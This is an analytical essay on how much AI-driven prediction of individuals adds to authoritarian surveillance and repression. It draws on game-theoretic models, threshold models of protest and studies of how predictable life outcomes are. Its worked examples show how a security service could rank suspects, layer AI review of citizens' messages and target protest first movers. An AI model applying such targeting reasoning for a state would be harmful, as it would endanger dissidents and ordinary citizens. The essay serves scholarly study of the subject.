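# How much predicting individuals' behavior would strengthen authoritarian control

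## What is being claimed, and how it could be tested

Benson and Goldstein (2026), two researchers at Vanderbilt University, report in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the Chinese company Geedge Networks had been trying to predict which citizens might become a political threat. They worked from leaked internal files of the company, which sells technology for censoring and monitoring the internet. Geedge's researchers wanted to use location histories, social ties and browsing records to profile each person they classed as "harmful", and to estimate what that person would do next and with whom. The company struggled to build this while United States restrictions were in force, according to *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026), a *New York Times* report on the findings. Benson and Goldstein say the accuracy of such systems is unclear and may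 fall short of their designers' hopes.

The company was attempting individualized behavioral prediction, which means estimating what a particular person will do from data about that person. Authoritarian governments have long wanted this, and they already have other ways of learning about their citizens. Mass surveillance collects data on a whole population, whether or not the police suspect anyone. Informants are civilians who secretly report to a security service on the people around them. The standard historical case is the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security, East Germany's secret police from 1950 to 1990. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, puts the Stasi's regular staff at almost 100,000 in 1989 and its informants, "according to some accounts", at between 500,000 and two million,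 in a country of about 16 million. Those accounts look high. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), a working paper by the same three scholars, cites one spy for every 66 citizens, or roughly 240,000.

On either count, a government like that knew a great deal about its people without any predictive model. So the quantity that matters is how much control a government gains from prediction beyond what its surveillance and informants already give it.

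### The strong claim and the skeptical one

The strong claim is that prediction lets a state stop dissent before it forms, and so makes dictatorship more durable. Benson and Goldstein argue for the part about dissent. They say that police used to find out what people had said or done and then punish them, whereas prediction lets the state act on what it expects a person to do. Coercion that comes before any open dissent is called preventive repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a scholarly work, makes the same argument that surveillance systems feed predictive policing, which makes "anticipatory repression" possible.

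Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most sweeping version of the claim. In a January 2026 essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and imagined an AI that reads all of a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that such a system could "infer the innermost details of every citizen's life" and that autocratic repression might become permanent. He was reasoning about AI much more powerful than today's, and he gives no measurement of how well anyone can make such inferences now.

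The usual evidence that digital technology makes dictatorships last longer is a comparison of average lifespans. Democracy Digest, citing Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. But much else changed around the end of the Cold War, so these averages can't show how much of the increase is due to digital technology.

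Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) take the other side in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that digital surveillance chills speech and identifies opponents, but deny that it can deliver "predictive, preemptive, large-scale control". Any predictive system needs a threshold above which officials treat a person as risky. A low threshold flags harmless people and causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents, so the ruler has to trade one kind of mistake against the other. They argue that better software will not remove this trade-off, because real opponents are rare, citizens change their habits once they know what the police look for, and local officials and vendors distort the data to please their superiors. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) raise a related concern about bureaucracy. They describe China's use of AI in policing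 as "a workaround, not a restructuring", because Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented agencies that carry it out. They add that the new systems may create vulnerabilities.

The two camps disagree more about the effects of errors than about how often they occur. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat a wrongly flagged citizen as a liability for the ruler. Benson and Goldstein think that inaccurate prediction can still serve repression, because it brings harmless people under suspicion and spreads fear. Who is right probably depends on what the police do after someone is flagged. Wrongly imprisoning a person turns a whole family against the regime, whereas quietly reading one more file may do the regime almost no harm.

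### Four tasks and one imagined activist

The claim is hard to assess partly because "AI surveillance" covers four tasks. A security service has to find a person, predict what they will do, tailor an action to them, and carry it out. A tool can be excellent at one of these and useless at another.

Suppose a schoolteacher in a provincial city wants to take a petition about a polluted river to the capital. She has told four friends and posted nothing online.

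Mass surveillance mostly helps with finding her. Phone records place the five friends in the same apartment on three evenings, and a booking system holds her train ticket. This is identification, or establishing who a person is or what they have already done. But thousands of other people in the city also met friends three times that month, so an officer couldn't pick her out from the raw records without already having a reason to look.

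If one of the four friends is an informant, the police learn the plan and the date without having to infer them. They also learn that she is terrified of losing her post and has recently quarreled with one of the others. Such details can go into a psychological profile, a description of a person's motives, fears, weaknesses and relationships used to predict or influence that person. The informant can also help the police influence her, by talking her out of the trip or starting a rumor. But the police must already have recruited somebody close to her, and that person may exaggerate or lie.

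A predictive model would only compare her records with those of past petitioners and estimate the probability that she will travel to petition within the month. That might be 3 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for an average resident. An officer would then know that she is worth a look, but not whether a threat to her job, a promise to clean the river or a quiet word from the principal would stop her. Somebody would still have to deliver the threat or watch for her at the station.

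A model's score for a person adds almost nothing if a friend has already informed on her, but if no one has, the score may be the only reason anyone opens her file. By this reasoning, prediction should help a government most where it has plenty of data and few informants, and help little where it lacks the officers to act.

One petitioner's case shows how easily predicting a person's behavior can be confused with locating him. A 2022 *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, described Zhang Yuqiao, then 74, who had spent most of his adult life seeking compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. He used to reach Beijing by staying off the main highways. To get past the newer surveillance systems, he turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys several train tickets to false destinations. He takes all these precautions to avoid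 being found. After his decades of petitions, anyone could have guessed without a model that he would try again. The reporters called the new technologies "largely unproven".

Arguments on both sides also mix prediction with other means of control. Amodei fears permanent repression partly because armed drones would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse, which is a matter of enforcement rather than prediction. The failures that Anastasopoulos and Lian cite are also mostly about something other than prediction. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest, but the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop. In Iran, the state used street cameras to detect women without headscarves, and women continued to defy the dress code. These cases show that control through technology can provoke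 people or fail to frighten them, but they provide little evidence about whether a state can forecast what an individual will do.

### What rulers cannot see, and how predictions go wrong

Prediction appeals to dictators because repression makes people hide their real political views. They keep quiet or feign loyalty out of fear, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) formally models each person as choosing how much dissent to show based on how strongly they want to dissent, how bold they are, and how likely punishment seems. A contented citizen and a furious but timid one can therefore behave identically, and police who watch only open behavior cannot tell them apart.

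Surveillance can make this worse. People who believe they may be watched censor themselves (the chilling effect), so a government that frightens its critics into silence also loses track of who they are. Frantz and colleagues think new technology can ease the problem by detecting sources of discontent before they grow. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that a system trained on a fearful population learns from evasive and censored signals. The disagreement seems to depend on whether hidden opinions leave traces that people cannot easily fake. People can easily stop posting complaints, but it is much harder to change whom they visit, what they read and where they travel, all at once and for years.

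A prediction system can flag a harmless person as a threat (a false positive) or miss a real opponent (a false negative). Two measures summarize these errors. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real opponents, and recall is the share of real opponents whom the system flags. In an invented city of 100,000 adults with 50 real opponents, a model that flags 200 people, 20 of them correctly, has a precision of 10 percent and a recall of 40 percent.

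Interpreting those numbers requires the base rate, the share of real opponents in the population searched, which is 0.05 percent in this city. When opponents are this rare, even an accurate model flags mostly harmless people. Yet someone on the list of 200 is 200 times likelier to be an opponent than a resident picked at random. The list is a terrible basis for mass arrest but could be quite good for deciding where a dozen officers should spend their week.

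### Arrests, dissent and survival

If a government installs such a system, researchers may measure whether arrests and other coercion increase, whether dissent falls, or whether the regime lasts longer. Readers often mistake a result about one of these for a result about another. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, groups earlier work in much the same way. It separates Xu Xu's finding that digital surveillance increases targeted repression from studies of protest and of regime duration.

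Frantz and colleagues examined all three outcomes with the same data. They combined expert ratings of six practices, such as internet filtering, social media monitoring and shutdowns, into an index of digital repression, and followed dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. Their results concern surveillance and censorship, since none of the six practices is prediction.

The paper considers whether digital tools might replace violence by heading off the protests that provoke it, or make violence easier to aim. Targeted repression, which is coercion against chosen individuals, tends to cause less backlash than indiscriminate repression, which falls on whole groups. A ruler who can identify specific opponents therefore has less reason to hold back. Torture and political killings rose when digital repression rose, which fits the second possibility. The paper gives the example of Egypt, where the government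 broke into dissidents' phones and used what it found to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

By contrast, a one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered the chance of a protest in a given year by about 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent.

Regimes with more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against a baseline of 3.7 percent, but this result lost its statistical significance under other standard methods. As a given regime increased its own digital repression, the effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero. The link between fewer protests and a longer-lived regime is weaker than it looks, partly because protests brought down only 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017.

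### Inferring cause without an experiment

Researchers cannot assign secret police at random, and simple comparisons mislead. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji Jing, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI, including "predictive crime prevention", as a main driver. That figure doesn't show what would have happened without AI, and it measures crime rather than dissent. Frantz and colleagues' example of Cambodia has a similar weakness. Anti-government protests there fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 after the government stepped up digital repression, but the government had also used brute force. Comparisons between places can mislead too, because governments watch most closely where they expect trouble. Heavy surveillance and heavy dissent can therefore appear together even if surveillance reduces dissent.

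Researchers mainly use two designs to get around this. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how much an outcome changed in places that an intervention reached, such as counties that bought a police system, with how much it changed in places the intervention did not reach. If the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the intervention.

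The other design relies on an instrumental variable, an outside influence that pushed some places toward more surveillance and could have affected the outcome only through that surveillance. The order in which a supplier happened to lay its cables might qualify. Researchers then use only the differences in surveillance that this influence explains, which excludes those that arose because officials expected unrest.

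To isolate what prediction adds, either design would need to compare places with the same cameras and informants, where only some police forces also had a predictive model. Where a government buys cameras and prediction software as one package, the estimate covers both, and most of the effect could come from the cameras.

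## What theory says better information about individuals is worth

Political scientists have argued both that a secret police force would imprison more people if it became much better at telling real opponents from everyone else, and that it would imprison fewer. They disagree mostly about what a ruler does with people he is unsure of.

### More arrests or fewer

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu argues that better surveillance should lead a ruler to arrest more people and spend less on the public. A protest large enough to worry a ruler needs radicals, who are hostile enough to organize it, and moderates, who make up the numbers. The ruler can jail the radicals, or he can keep the moderates at home by spending on things that everyone receives, such as schools and pensions. This welfare wins over moderates fairly cheaply, and the radicals, though still hostile, have no crowd to lead.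 Arresting radicals is cheaper still, but the ruler has to know who they are, and people hide their views when they fear punishment. So he pays for welfare when he has a poor chance of finding the radicals, and he arrests them and cuts the welfare once surveillance gives him a good chance. Xu's data from Chinese counties fit both predictions.

The argument works only if the dictator has no better options. Xu rules out mass repression as an everyday tool because it provokes backlash, damages the economy and can split the elite. He also rules out bribing radicals one at a time, because it is expensive and either side can break the bargain later. He limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income, since a ruler with plenty of money has less need to choose between repression and co-optation.

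In this theory, surveillance helps the state find people. For example, Xu describes a Chinese system that alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing. Prediction would add something only if it could identify radicals who were not yet on any list.

The political scientist Christoph Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, expects rulers to differ in how they treat people whom the police merely suspect. A "cost-minimizing" ruler cares about precision, so he leaves suspects alone until the evidence is good. A "power-maximizing" ruler tolerates no opposition, so he cares about recall and would rather jail innocent people than miss a real opponent.

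In an invented example, the same improvement in information leads the cautious ruler to jail more people and the ruthless ruler to jail fewer. The police have 1,000 suspects, 100 of whom are real opponents. At first they cannot tell the suspects apart, so each has a 10 percent chance of being an opponent. The cautious ruler jails only people who are more likely than not to be opponents, so he jails nobody. The ruthless ruler jails anyone whose chance is above 5 percent, so he jails all 1,000. Better surveillance then sorts the suspects into 150 people with a 60 percent chance each and 850 people with a chance of about 1 percent. Both rulers now jail only those 150.

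Arrests have gone up by 150 under the cautious ruler and down by 850 under the ruthless one. The cautious ruler has locked up 90 opponents whom he would otherwise have left alone. The ruthless ruler already had all 100 in prison and now misses ten of them, but he gains by having 850 fewer people to guard and 850 fewer angry families.

Steinert also expects well-informed police to change their methods. Arrests frighten other people, but they also breed resentment because everybody can see who is responsible. Where people already assume that the police will catch them, the police have less need to make examples. They also have agents close enough to opponents to harm them in secret, by spreading rumors or turning friends against each other. Steinert calls this silent repression. The Stasi's version was decomposition (*Zersetzung*), covert harassment tailored to the individual to break up groups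 and wear people down. His data from East German counties in the 1980s fit both the fall in arrests and the change of methods. Silent repression is part of the task of tailoring an action to a person, because it takes more than a list of names. To split two friends with a rumor, for example, the police have to know something about both of them.

It is hard to say in advance which prediction applies to a given government. Steinert classifies East Germany as power-maximizing because it aimed to control every part of social life, but a government may jail suspects freely in a region with unrest and mostly ignore them elsewhere. A theory with two kinds of ruler can fit almost any result unless researchers first classify the ruler using evidence other than his arrests.

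### How many innocent people a ruler punishes

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) models the ruthless ruler's choice, with Stalin in mind. Each citizen in the model is either an enemy of the regime or passive. The ruler knows how many enemies there are but not who they are. His secret police label every citizen, and each label is correct with probability ρ. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. The ruler therefore kills or imprisons people labeled as enemies until the share of real enemies among everyone else falls to that limit.

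Let α be the share of enemies at the start, θ the share at which a revolt succeeds, and s the precision of the labels. Precision depends on accuracy and on the base rate: s = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)). If the ruler removes a fraction m of the population, then α − sm enemies remain among 1 − m people. Setting that ratio equal to θ gives the number he has to remove:

m = (α − θ) / (s − θ)

Suppose that 10 percent of people are enemies and that a revolt succeeds above 5 percent. The formula then gives these results.

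| Labels that are correct | Precision | People removed per 1,000 | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 53 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 111 | 56 |
| 80% | 31% | 194 | 134 |
| 70% | 21% | 321 | 255 |

The ruler is equally safe in every row, and the number of real enemies he removes rises only from 53 to 66 as the labels get worse. The drawback of poor information for him is that he must kill and imprison more people, which is why Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) conclude in the published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, that a rational dictator with bad information will knowingly punish innocent people.

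The ruler in the 2007 model can also hold elections, though, and more accurate labels make repression more attractive by comparison. Better information could therefore spare people under rulers who would have repressed anyway, but lead other rulers to repress instead of holding elections. This partly reconciles the two predictions about arrests, since Xu describes a ruler who turns to repression because he can now target it, while Steinert describes one who was already repressing and can now target people more accurately.

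The model leaves out the anger that wrongful punishment causes, which Anastasopoulos and Lian emphasize. Suppose that each innocent person removed turns one relative into an enemy. With labels that are 90 percent correct, the ruler would remove 111 people in every 1,000, and enemies would make up about 11 percent of those who remained, more than when he started. Information would then be worth far more to him, because terror based on poor labels would leave him less safe than doing nothing.

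Evidence from Stalin's archives fits the model but doesn't really test it. In 1930 the police were after better-off peasants, whom they could recognize by their land and livestock, and they executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested. In 1937, when Stalin believed that enemies were hiding everywhere, including in the Communist Party, they executed or imprisoned 85 percent. Nikolai Ezhov, then head of the secret police, told his officials it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". Both campaigns took place in a single country, and Sonin conceded in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* (2008) that they cannot prove the model.

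The model by Gregory and colleagues also has trouble explaining the size of the 1937 terror. Ezhov's original order allowed for 75,950 executions, and the police carried out almost 387,000 under it. The model assumes that Stalin wanted the increase. He approved many of the higher limits, but regional police chiefs also lobbied for them, and the secret police raised some limits without the Politburo's approval. Some victims probably died because officials were competing to look zealous, and better information about citizens would not have saved them.

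### What happens when opponents respond

The political scientists Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model an opposition that can organize, unlike the enemies in Gregory's model. The government decides how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, which here includes surveillance. At the same time, an opposition group decides how much effort, p, to put into mobilizing people. S(r) is the probability that the government stifles the group before it poses any challenge, and G(p) is the probability that the group brings down the government if it isn't stifled. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S(r)) × G(p). Digital technology makes both repression and mobilization easier, because phones and social media help organizers as well as police.

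The government represses more when it expects a more active opposition, and the opposition does less when it expects more repression, because its work is then more likely to fail. Better technology increases repression for two reasons. It makes repression easier, and it gives the government more to fear by making it easier for the opposition to organize. Better technology also makes the government more likely to stifle the opposition early. Both results hold even if the technology helps only the opposition.

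Better technology can first raise and then lower the risk that a regime falls. Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and each side's cost is its effort squared divided by 2t, where t is the level of technology. The probability that the government falls is then t / (1 + t²)². That is 22 percent when t is 0.25, peaks at 32 percent when t is about 0.58, and drops to 25 percent at t = 1 and 3 percent at t = 3. Nobody knows what value of t a real country has, so we cannot use the example to tell which side of the peak China or Iran is on.

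If technology helps only the government, the government's risk of falling drops steadily as the technology improves. Prediction software is probably this kind of technology. Dragu and Lupu give facial recognition as an example of a tool that may be of little use to opposition groups, and risk scores on ordinary citizens would probably be even less useful to them.

This model is about how easily a government can repress opposition. It has one opposition group, and the government never represses the wrong people by mistake, so knowing whom to repress has no value in it. The model does bear on how to read the evidence, though, because recorded violence can fall while control tightens if a government stifles every group before it can protest.

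### Which people a protest depends on

Of these theories, only Xu's, which distinguishes radicals from moderates, makes it matter which opponent the police remove. It also matters a great deal in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which gives each person a threshold, the number of other people who must join a riot or protest before that person will. Estimating someone's threshold would be individualized behavioral prediction in the strict sense, because a threshold describes what that person will do in given circumstances.

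In a hypothetical crowd of 100, one person will protest even if nobody else does. Another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to someone who needs 99. The first person starts, and each new protester brings in the next until all 100 are protesting.

If the police remove the first mover beforehand, nobody protests. If they remove one person at random, only the people with lower thresholds than that person protest. Removing the person whose threshold is 30, for example, leaves 30 protesters. Averaged over all 100 possible removals, 49.5 people protest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, also found that about half the crowd protested on average when they simulated random gaps of this kind. Knowing exactly whom to arrest therefore prevents about 50 more people from protesting than a random arrest does.

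Now suppose that two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. If the police arrest any one person, the other 99 still protest, because someone else has the same threshold. Two arrests can stop the protest only if the police take both people with a threshold of 0, and a random pair of arrests has a 1 in 4,950 chance of doing that.

Even imperfect predictions would help the police. In the crowd with spares, arresting ten people at random stops the protest only about 1 percent of the time. But if a predictive model identifies the 20 people with the lowest thresholds, without ranking them, and the police arrest any ten of them, the protest stalls at fewer than ten people 68 percent of the time.

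The same list would help the police much less in other crowds. In the original crowd, where every threshold belongs to one person, ten random arrests already cut the protest to about eight people on average, so the list adds little. In a crowd with ten people at each threshold from 0 to 9, ten arrests work only if they catch all ten first movers, and ten names chosen at random from the list of 20 would include them all about once in 185,000 tries. Rough prediction helps the police most when first movers have replacements, but not so many that the police can't arrest enough of them.

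Real crowds are more complicated, and some of the complications make the police's task harder. Granovetter pointed out that people pay more attention to their friends. Suppose someone will join once half the crowd has, but counts each friend as two people. If 48 of 100 people are protesting, including 15 of his 20 friends, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, just over half, so he joins. The police would therefore need to know people's relationships as well as their thresholds.

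The size of a protest also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Granovetter imagined a city with the same even spread of thresholds, where crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37 percent of them, nobody is willing to go first. In another 14 percent, exactly one person will go first and nobody will join a lone protester. So about half of the crowds produce at most one protester, although opinions in the city never change.

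People also act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of joining that rises as the crowd grows. In one version, someone who would normally wait for 10 percent of the crowd still has about a 12 percent chance of joining at each step when nobody else has. They tested crowds with an average threshold of 25 percent. With fixed thresholds, participation spread widely in only a quarter of the crowds of 100. With randomness added, it spread widely in all of them, and even faster in crowds of 1,000, because whenever too few people had joined to meet the next person's threshold, someone eventually joined by chance.

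This weakens the case for hunting down first movers. If a government removes all of them from a large and angry crowd, somebody else may go first. It also means that the outcome in a large crowd depends more on overall discontent, which a government could estimate without predicting what any particular person will do.

### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can bring a few of them into the open. Their support makes the opposition look stronger still, so more people join, and a government that seemed secure may collapse.

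In Granovetter's crowd, a small change in one person can stop a protest from growing. If the person who would join one protester becomes slightly more nervous and waits for two, a change nobody else in the square could notice, the protest ends with one person instead of 100.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the argument to the East European revolutions of 1989, which surprised leaders, participants and observers. By suppressing their dislike of their governments, East Europeans had misled everyone, "including themselves", about whether an uprising could succeed. Better spying could not have removed all of this uncertainty, because a person who has never stood in a crowd of 10,000 facing riot police may not know whether he would stay.

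Behavioral data could solve part of the problem, since habits are harder to fake than words. But software has to learn from examples, and a government's examples of opponents are mostly people who have spoken out or whom the police have caught. Someone who has kept quiet for 20 years may behave quite differently. A system trained on known dissidents could be good at finding people like them but poor at finding the silent citizens on whom Kuran's argument depends.

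Thresholds are harder to estimate because people reveal them only when a crowd forms. A government that has already put down one protest could use phone location records to see who came when there were 50 people in the square and who came only after there were 5,000, which is close to measuring thresholds directly. But these measurements go out of date, because arresting the people who came early changes how dangerous protest looks to everyone else. A rumor that soldiers were refusing to shoot would also change this, and could lower thousands of thresholds in one evening.

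Near a tipping point, even good estimates of people's thresholds may not be enough to predict what a crowd will do. In Granovetter's example, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just over. A model is very unlikely to estimate the spread of thresholds that precisely. Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness in individual behavior removes this sudden jump, but that outcomes stayed unpredictable in crowds with weaker grievances, because a chance first mover sometimes set off the crowd and sometimes did not.

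A ruler can still benefit from prediction without knowing when a revolt will come. In the ten-arrest example, the police needed only a rough list of the people most likely to revolt first. Kuran's argument is a strong reason to doubt that revolutions can be forecast, but a much weaker reason to doubt that rulers can use data to make them rarer.

Dragu and Lupu suggest that a government may also be able to measure discontent without frightening people into silence. Listening to every landline call would have cost too much, but searching digital messages is cheap. A government can let people complain online, see how widespread the complaints are, and delete only the posts that might bring a crowd together. They think China may have used the internet in this way. The government mostly learns the general mood from such complaints, and only while people keep talking. Xu argues that rulers therefore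 have an incentive to hide their repression and to leave people unsure whom they are targeting.

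## How accurately individual behavior can be predicted

Police can do a lot with a list of the 20 people most likely to start a protest, if the list is accurate. Its accuracy depends on how rare such people are and how well anyone can predict an individual's behavior.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a government that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is 99 percent accurate. Suppose this means that the system correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of the harmless people. On average, it then flags 9.9 of the ten threats, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is therefore 9.9 in 10,010, or about 0.1 percent.

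The precision formula in Gregory and colleagues' model assumed that labels were equally accurate for enemies and for everyone else. If the two rates can differ, with b the base rate, r the recall, and f the share of harmless people whom the system flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Half of the people on the list are real threats only when the system flags as many harmless people as threats. With ten threats in a million people, it could flag only about ten harmless people, or one in 100,000. The system in the example flags one in 100 harmless people, so it would have to make a thousand times fewer of these mistakes while still catching nearly every threat.

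Precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, depends as much on which people the police screen as on the system's error rates. At the same error rates, precision is far higher in a group where threats are more common.

| Real threats in the group searched | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The base rate also depends on whom the government fears. Ten in a million may be about right for people who could organize a national movement. It is surely too low for people who would join a strike if their wages stopped, so a system that looked for them would raise fewer false alarms for each person it correctly identified.

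### Why better software may not remove the errors

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". That is true of the formula, but more processing power could change the numbers that go into it. A system that flagged only one harmless person in 100,000 would avoid the problem. So they also have to explain why error rates would stay high, and they give two reasons.

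Predictions become less accurate when people adapt to them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police watch for certain keywords, routes or contacts, people who have something to hide will change them, and a model trained on last year's behavior will rely on habits that dissidents have dropped. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to match.

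Predictions are also less accurate because officials distort the data. Local officials underreport trouble when their superiors want calm and inflate it when their superiors want vigilance. Vendors overstate their products' reliability. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a ruler may end up with numbers that look precise but mean little.

Both points have merit, but adaptation has drawbacks for dissidents too. Someone who leaves her phone at home every Thursday evening creates a gap in her records that can itself be a predictable pattern. More importantly, the precautions that prevent accurate prediction also make it harder to organize, because an activist who never posts anything cannot recruit strangers online. A government could therefore gain control even as its predictions became less accurate.

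The point about distorted data applies best to data that officials write themselves, such as incident reports. A phone network logs locations regardless of what local officials want. But the past cases used to train a model to identify threats come from the police, and may reflect whom they tend to arrest more than who endangers the regime.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect errors to make policy unstable. They describe "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around sensitive moments, provokes anger, and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy, which Beijing relaxed on December 7, 2022, after protests in several cities. The example fits the pattern, but the protesters were angry about lockdowns of whole cities, so it is weak evidence about the effects of errors in predicting individuals' behavior.

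### Ways around the arithmetic

A security service can rank people by score and read only as many files as it has time for, instead of flagging everyone above a fixed line. Suppose a population of one million includes ten real threats. The scores of harmless people follow a bell curve, and the scores of threats follow another of the same width but centered higher, so that a line halfway between them classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. If the service raises the line until only one harmless person in 100,000 scores above it, the system flags about ten harmless people and six or seven of the ten threats. It misses three or four threats but raises 9,990 fewer false alarms than it would with the halfway line. Real scores rarely follow bell curves so far into the extremes, but the example shows that many false alarms result from where the service sets the line, which it can change.

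The police can also start with known dissidents and search among their friends and contacts. If one in 100 of these people is a real threat, half of those the original system flags will be real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify people whom the state already suspects and help officers sort leads, but they criticize attempts to find risky people among millions without prior reason for suspicion. Searching only among known contacts has limits, though. It will miss anyone who has no link to a known dissident, and police already have the most informants and files among these contacts, so prediction probably adds less there.

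Cheap AI review weakens another of their objections, that human checks create a bottleneck. At half an hour per file, officers would need 5,000 hours to check 10,000 files, about a year's work for three people. A city of a million people could afford that once, though perhaps not every month. Having a language model read each person's messages instead would cost very little. Suppose this second check is also right 99 percent of the time about both groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first scan. It would clear all but 100 of the harmless people and keep 9.8 of the threats on average, which raises the share of flagged people who are threats from 0.1 to 9 percent. A third check of the same quality would raise it to about 91 percent. But a check that rereads the same records will tend to repeat the same mistakes, so each new check needs information that the earlier ones lacked.

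A ruler who doesn't care about innocent people, like the "power-maximizing" ruler in Steinert's theory, could act against all 10,000 people the system flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such errors teach citizens that obedience won't keep them safe. But if the police only read those people's mail, or quietly stopped them from buying train tickets during a party congress, most would never learn that the system had flagged them.

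The trouble these errors cause also depends on how accurately anyone can predict individual behavior, and the 99 percent accuracy assumed so far is very generous.

### Predicting what happens in people's lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities. The 160 teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family was evicted, and whether the main caregiver lost a job.

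The organizers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect forecast. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were small for families that did not experience the event and large for those that did. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 percent of families in the training data had been evicted, which is still 6,000 times the base rate of threats in the example above.

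The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement in R² over a model with a single variable was only 0.01.

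The few predictable outcomes were mostly things that persist, such as the child's height, the household's income, and whether the caregiver was still married to the child's other parent. With dissent, however, a government has most to gain from predicting changes, such as somebody's first petition.

The data in both studies came from surveys of a few thousand families, and the forecasts reached six years ahead. Governments have more recent records on far more people. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, tried to use that kind of data. They turned the official records of about six million people in Denmark, including jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses, into sequences of events, and trained a model called life2vec on them much as one trains a language model on sentences. It predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die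 within four years. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, about 11 percent better than the alternatives. This is a real improvement, but most people do not choose when they die, and health records are unusually good evidence about death. The model also predicted people's answers to some personality questions better than chance.

Having a child is closer to a decision. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 contest in which 147 researchers used records up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams had official records on everyone in that age group, about six million people. The best model correctly identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. A version of life2vec and a language model,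 both adapted to the task, did slightly worse than an older method that combines many decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people improved predictions very little.

Suppose that a police service could predict dissent as well as that model predicted births. The model wrongly predicted a birth for 9 percent of the people who had no child. Among a million people, ten of them threats, the service would catch about six threats and wrongly flag 90,000 people. Ranking people by score would help somewhat. If the scores followed bell curves as before, the 10,000 highest scorers would include two or three of the ten threats, compared with an average of 0.1 among 10,000 people chosen at random.

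Using more models would not necessarily help. Among people in the Dutch test who had a child, the five best models all missed the same 21 percent, and combining models did not improve the predictions. Repeated AI review has the same weakness when every reviewer reads the same records.

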